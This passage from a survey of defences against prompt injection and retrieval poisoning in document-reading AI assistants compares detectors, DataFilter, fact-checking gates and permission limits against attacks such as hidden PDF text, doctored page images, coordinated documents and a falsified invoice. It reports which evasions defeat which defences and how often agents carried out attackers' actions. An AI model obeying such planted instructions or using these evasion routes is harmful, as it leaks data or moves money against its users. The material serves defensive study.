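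The paper's abstract claims that every filter at ingestion fails, but the proof covers only filters that use embeddings and sentinel queries. It doesn't cover checks of who sent a document or whether its text matches the displayed page, because these use other information.

Pathak and Sharma propose a detector that flags a group of recent documents if the system retrieves them for only one question. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads, it caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They expect that an attacker could evade it by waiting until the documents are no longer recent, choosing a popular question, spreading the attack over several questions or sending fake queries. They did not test any of these.

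This detector could wrongly flag a company's invoices even without an attack. The honest uploads in the test were documents that many users asked about. A new set of Harrow invoices would also be recent, but perhaps only one clerk would ever ask about them.

None of these index defences has a published test on page images or on retrievers such as ColPali, which keep many vectors for each page:

| Defence | Tested on images | Tested on multi-vector retrieval |
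|---|---|---|
| Hub detector (February 2026) | Yes, on photographs | No |
| Admission gate (June 2026) | No, text only | No |
| Retrieval-time detector (August 2026) | No, text only | No |

The gate's count could in principle use MaxSim scores instead of single dot products. But ColPali and GME largely resisted pages designed to match every question, so hubs are not the main danger for document retrievers. The doctored pages that worked against these two models targeted one question and never ranked first for unrelated ones, so a search for unusually popular items would probably miss them.

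Another defence limits the influence of each retrieved item. RobustRAG, as Pathak and Sharma describe it, answers from each passage separately and combines the answers, which works if only a minority of the passages are poisoned. That condition fails if ten coordinated documents fill the top ten results.

### Removing instructions before the model reads them

If a planted instruction gets through ingestion and retrieval, a filter can still remove it just before the model answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to do this. The filter reads the user's request u and the retrieved text x, then writes the text out again without the injected instructions. Training minimises

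L = −log p(x_clean | u, x)

where x_clean is the text as it was before the researchers added an instruction. The filter needs the request because some commands belong in a document. A pump manual may say "Do not exceed 80 psi", and a user who asks about pressure needs that sentence.

The researchers tested DataFilter on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools and read data containing planted instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, which has since been replaced. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

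| Defence | Plain instruction | Instruction marked as important | Instruction with details about the user or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| PromptGuard, a text classifier | 2.5% | 25.9% | 35.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 2.2% | 21.8% | 18.9% |
| Choosing the permitted tools in advance | 0.6% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| PromptArmor, which has GPT-4.1 find the instruction | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
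| DataFilter | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

PromptArmor did almost as well here, but on another benchmark, InjecAgent, it let through 10% to 11% of attacks on GPT-4o, while DataFilter let through at most 2%. DataFilter reduced the quality of ordinary work by about 1%.

The tests did not include optimised attacks, in which a program searches for wording that works. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced of these can break all existing defences. DataFilter reads only text, so it can't remove an instruction from a page image. It is also trained to remove instructions rather than check facts.

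Tables need extra care because the filter rewrites the data. Early versions sometimes invented an ending or repeated the text endlessly, and the researchers had to train the filter not to. It could also change a digit when copying a price list, but the benchmarks don't measure this separately. The filter processes each label and value in structured data separately, which preserves the format but might miss an instruction split across several cells, because each part could look harmless on its own.

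### Checking the facts behind an action

A filter that looks for instructions can't stop an agent from acting on false information, such as the inflated total on the Harrow invoice. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes that an agent should act only when separate software has confirmed the facts that would justify the action.

In one system, the model can propose an action but can't approve it. A written rule for each type of action lists what must be true first. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the content must match what the user asked for, and any attachment must be allowed. Separate programs check the web page's code, its visible text (by OCR) and its accessibility information for screen readers. A gate with fixed rules then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user, without relying on the model's claims about it.

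The researchers express the remaining risk as a sum:

Pr(unsafe approval) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

δ_schema is the chance that the rule omits an important fact, δ_impl is the chance that the agent bypasses the gate, and ε_p is the chance that a checking program confirms a false fact p. The formula doesn't show that the system is safe, but it tells an operator which errors to measure.

In 200 constructed tasks, the gate blocked all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 harmless tasks. With 140 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7%. When the gate used only one source of evidence, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs succeeded. In a separate set of 120 browser tasks, the gate again blocked every unsafe action but completed only 86% of the harmless tasks.

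Using another model to judge safety worked badly. On a sample of 500 tasks, a GPT-5.4 judge let through 99% of unsafe actions. The strongest version, which deliberated over several turns, still let through 79% of them and allowed only 71% of harmless tasks.

The gate's good results depend on checking programs that the researchers had already repaired. Four repairs reduced the share of attacks on these programs that got past the gate from 15% to none of 1,700. Without the repairs, an attack on several sources of evidence at once succeeded every time. Zhang and colleagues found no unsafe actions in a further test with adaptive, multi-step attacks, but they don't claim that the system would withstand new kinds of attack on the checking programs.

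Independent evidence may be hard to find for an invoice. The text layer and the page image both come from Harrow's file, so Harrow can put the same false bank details in both. OCR can confirm that an account number is on the page, but not that it belongs to the right supplier. To check the supplier, the system needs a source that Harrow doesn't control, such as the company's own supplier register.

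### Limiting what the model may do

The strongest argument for restricting a model's permissions is that doing so works even when every filter misses the attack. An assistant that can't send email or load pictures from outside addresses can't leak a contract by either route, whether the instruction came from white text, a resized picture or a table cell.

In one defence tested in AgentDojo, the model chose the tools it needed before it read any outside data. A request to summarise emails, for example, might require only the tool that reads them. This defence reduced the success rate of the strongest attacks from about 42% to between 6% and 7% without inspecting the data. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used tools that the task needed anyway.

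More elaborate designs track where each piece of information came from. Zhang and colleagues describe CaMeL as labelling values and following them through a controlled program, which can block untrusted values from reaching sensitive tools.

The objection to these designs is that useful work often requires a document to influence an action. An accounts agent, for example, has to read an invoice to know how much to pay. Wang and colleagues argue that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks and take considerable effort to build. These designs also don't stop an assistant from giving a false answer, because that requires no special permission.

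The agent could still do most of the work on Harrow's invoice with few permissions. It could read the file, take the bank details from the supplier register and prepare the payment, then leave a clerk to approve the amount. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that a person confirm financial transfers. An attack might still show the clerk a false amount, but it could no longer send the money without the clerk's approval.

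### Defences by attack route

"Tested" gives the result against attacks not designed to beat the defence.

| Attack route | Defence | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in PDFs | PhantomLint | Tested: found all 113 real cases | Untested |
| Hidden instructions in PDFs | *CrackedPDFs* detector | Tested: caught 971 of 973 | Untested |
| False or hidden text in PDFs | Liu and Ming's scanner | Tested: all 25 mechanisms in a self-test | Untested |
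| False or hidden text in PDFs | Reading the rendered page (probably used by Gemini's web chat) | Tested: 0 of 25 mechanisms worked | Defeated by a 120-page file |
| False values and hidden claims in Office files | Prism | Tested: no false answers in 84 trials | Untested |
| Hidden instructions in web pages | Sanitising, normalisation and citations | Tested: success fell from 24.9% to 4.7% | Tested: 28.9% to 5.4% |
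| Instructions printed in a page image | OCR followed by a text filter | Untested | Untested |
| Pictures that appear after resizing | Check of the frequency spectrum | Tested: 100% accurate on whole images | Defeated: accuracy fell to 62% |
| Instructions that appear in thumbnails | ScaleGuard | Tested: success fell from 61.4% to 24.3% | Tested: 42.5% to 15.0% |
| Adversarial watermarks | Reducing the page size | Tested: success fell from 98% to 17% on Qwen2.5-VL | Partly defeated: 33% |
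| Reordered tables | None | Untested | Untested |
| Doctored page images | VLM judge | Tested: accepted 1% to 22% of attacks | Defeated: accepted 86% to 100% |
| Doctored page images | Retrieving five pages instead of one | Tested: stopped the attack on CLIP and GME | Defeated on CLIP, but not on GME |
| False captions | Check that caption and picture match | Tested: caught none | Untested |
| Hubs | Hub detector | Tested: 9 of 10 found on photographs | Untested |
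| Hubs in text collections | Admission gate | Tested: caught 91% of hubs written as text | Defeated by ten coordinated documents |
| Coordinated documents | Retrieval-time detector | Tested: caught all 300 | Untested |
| Instructions in retrieved text | DataFilter | Tested: at most 1.2% succeeded on AgentDojo | Untested against optimised attacks |
| Unsafe actions by agents | Evidence checks | Tested: blocked all 140 | Tested: none succeeded, in limited trials |
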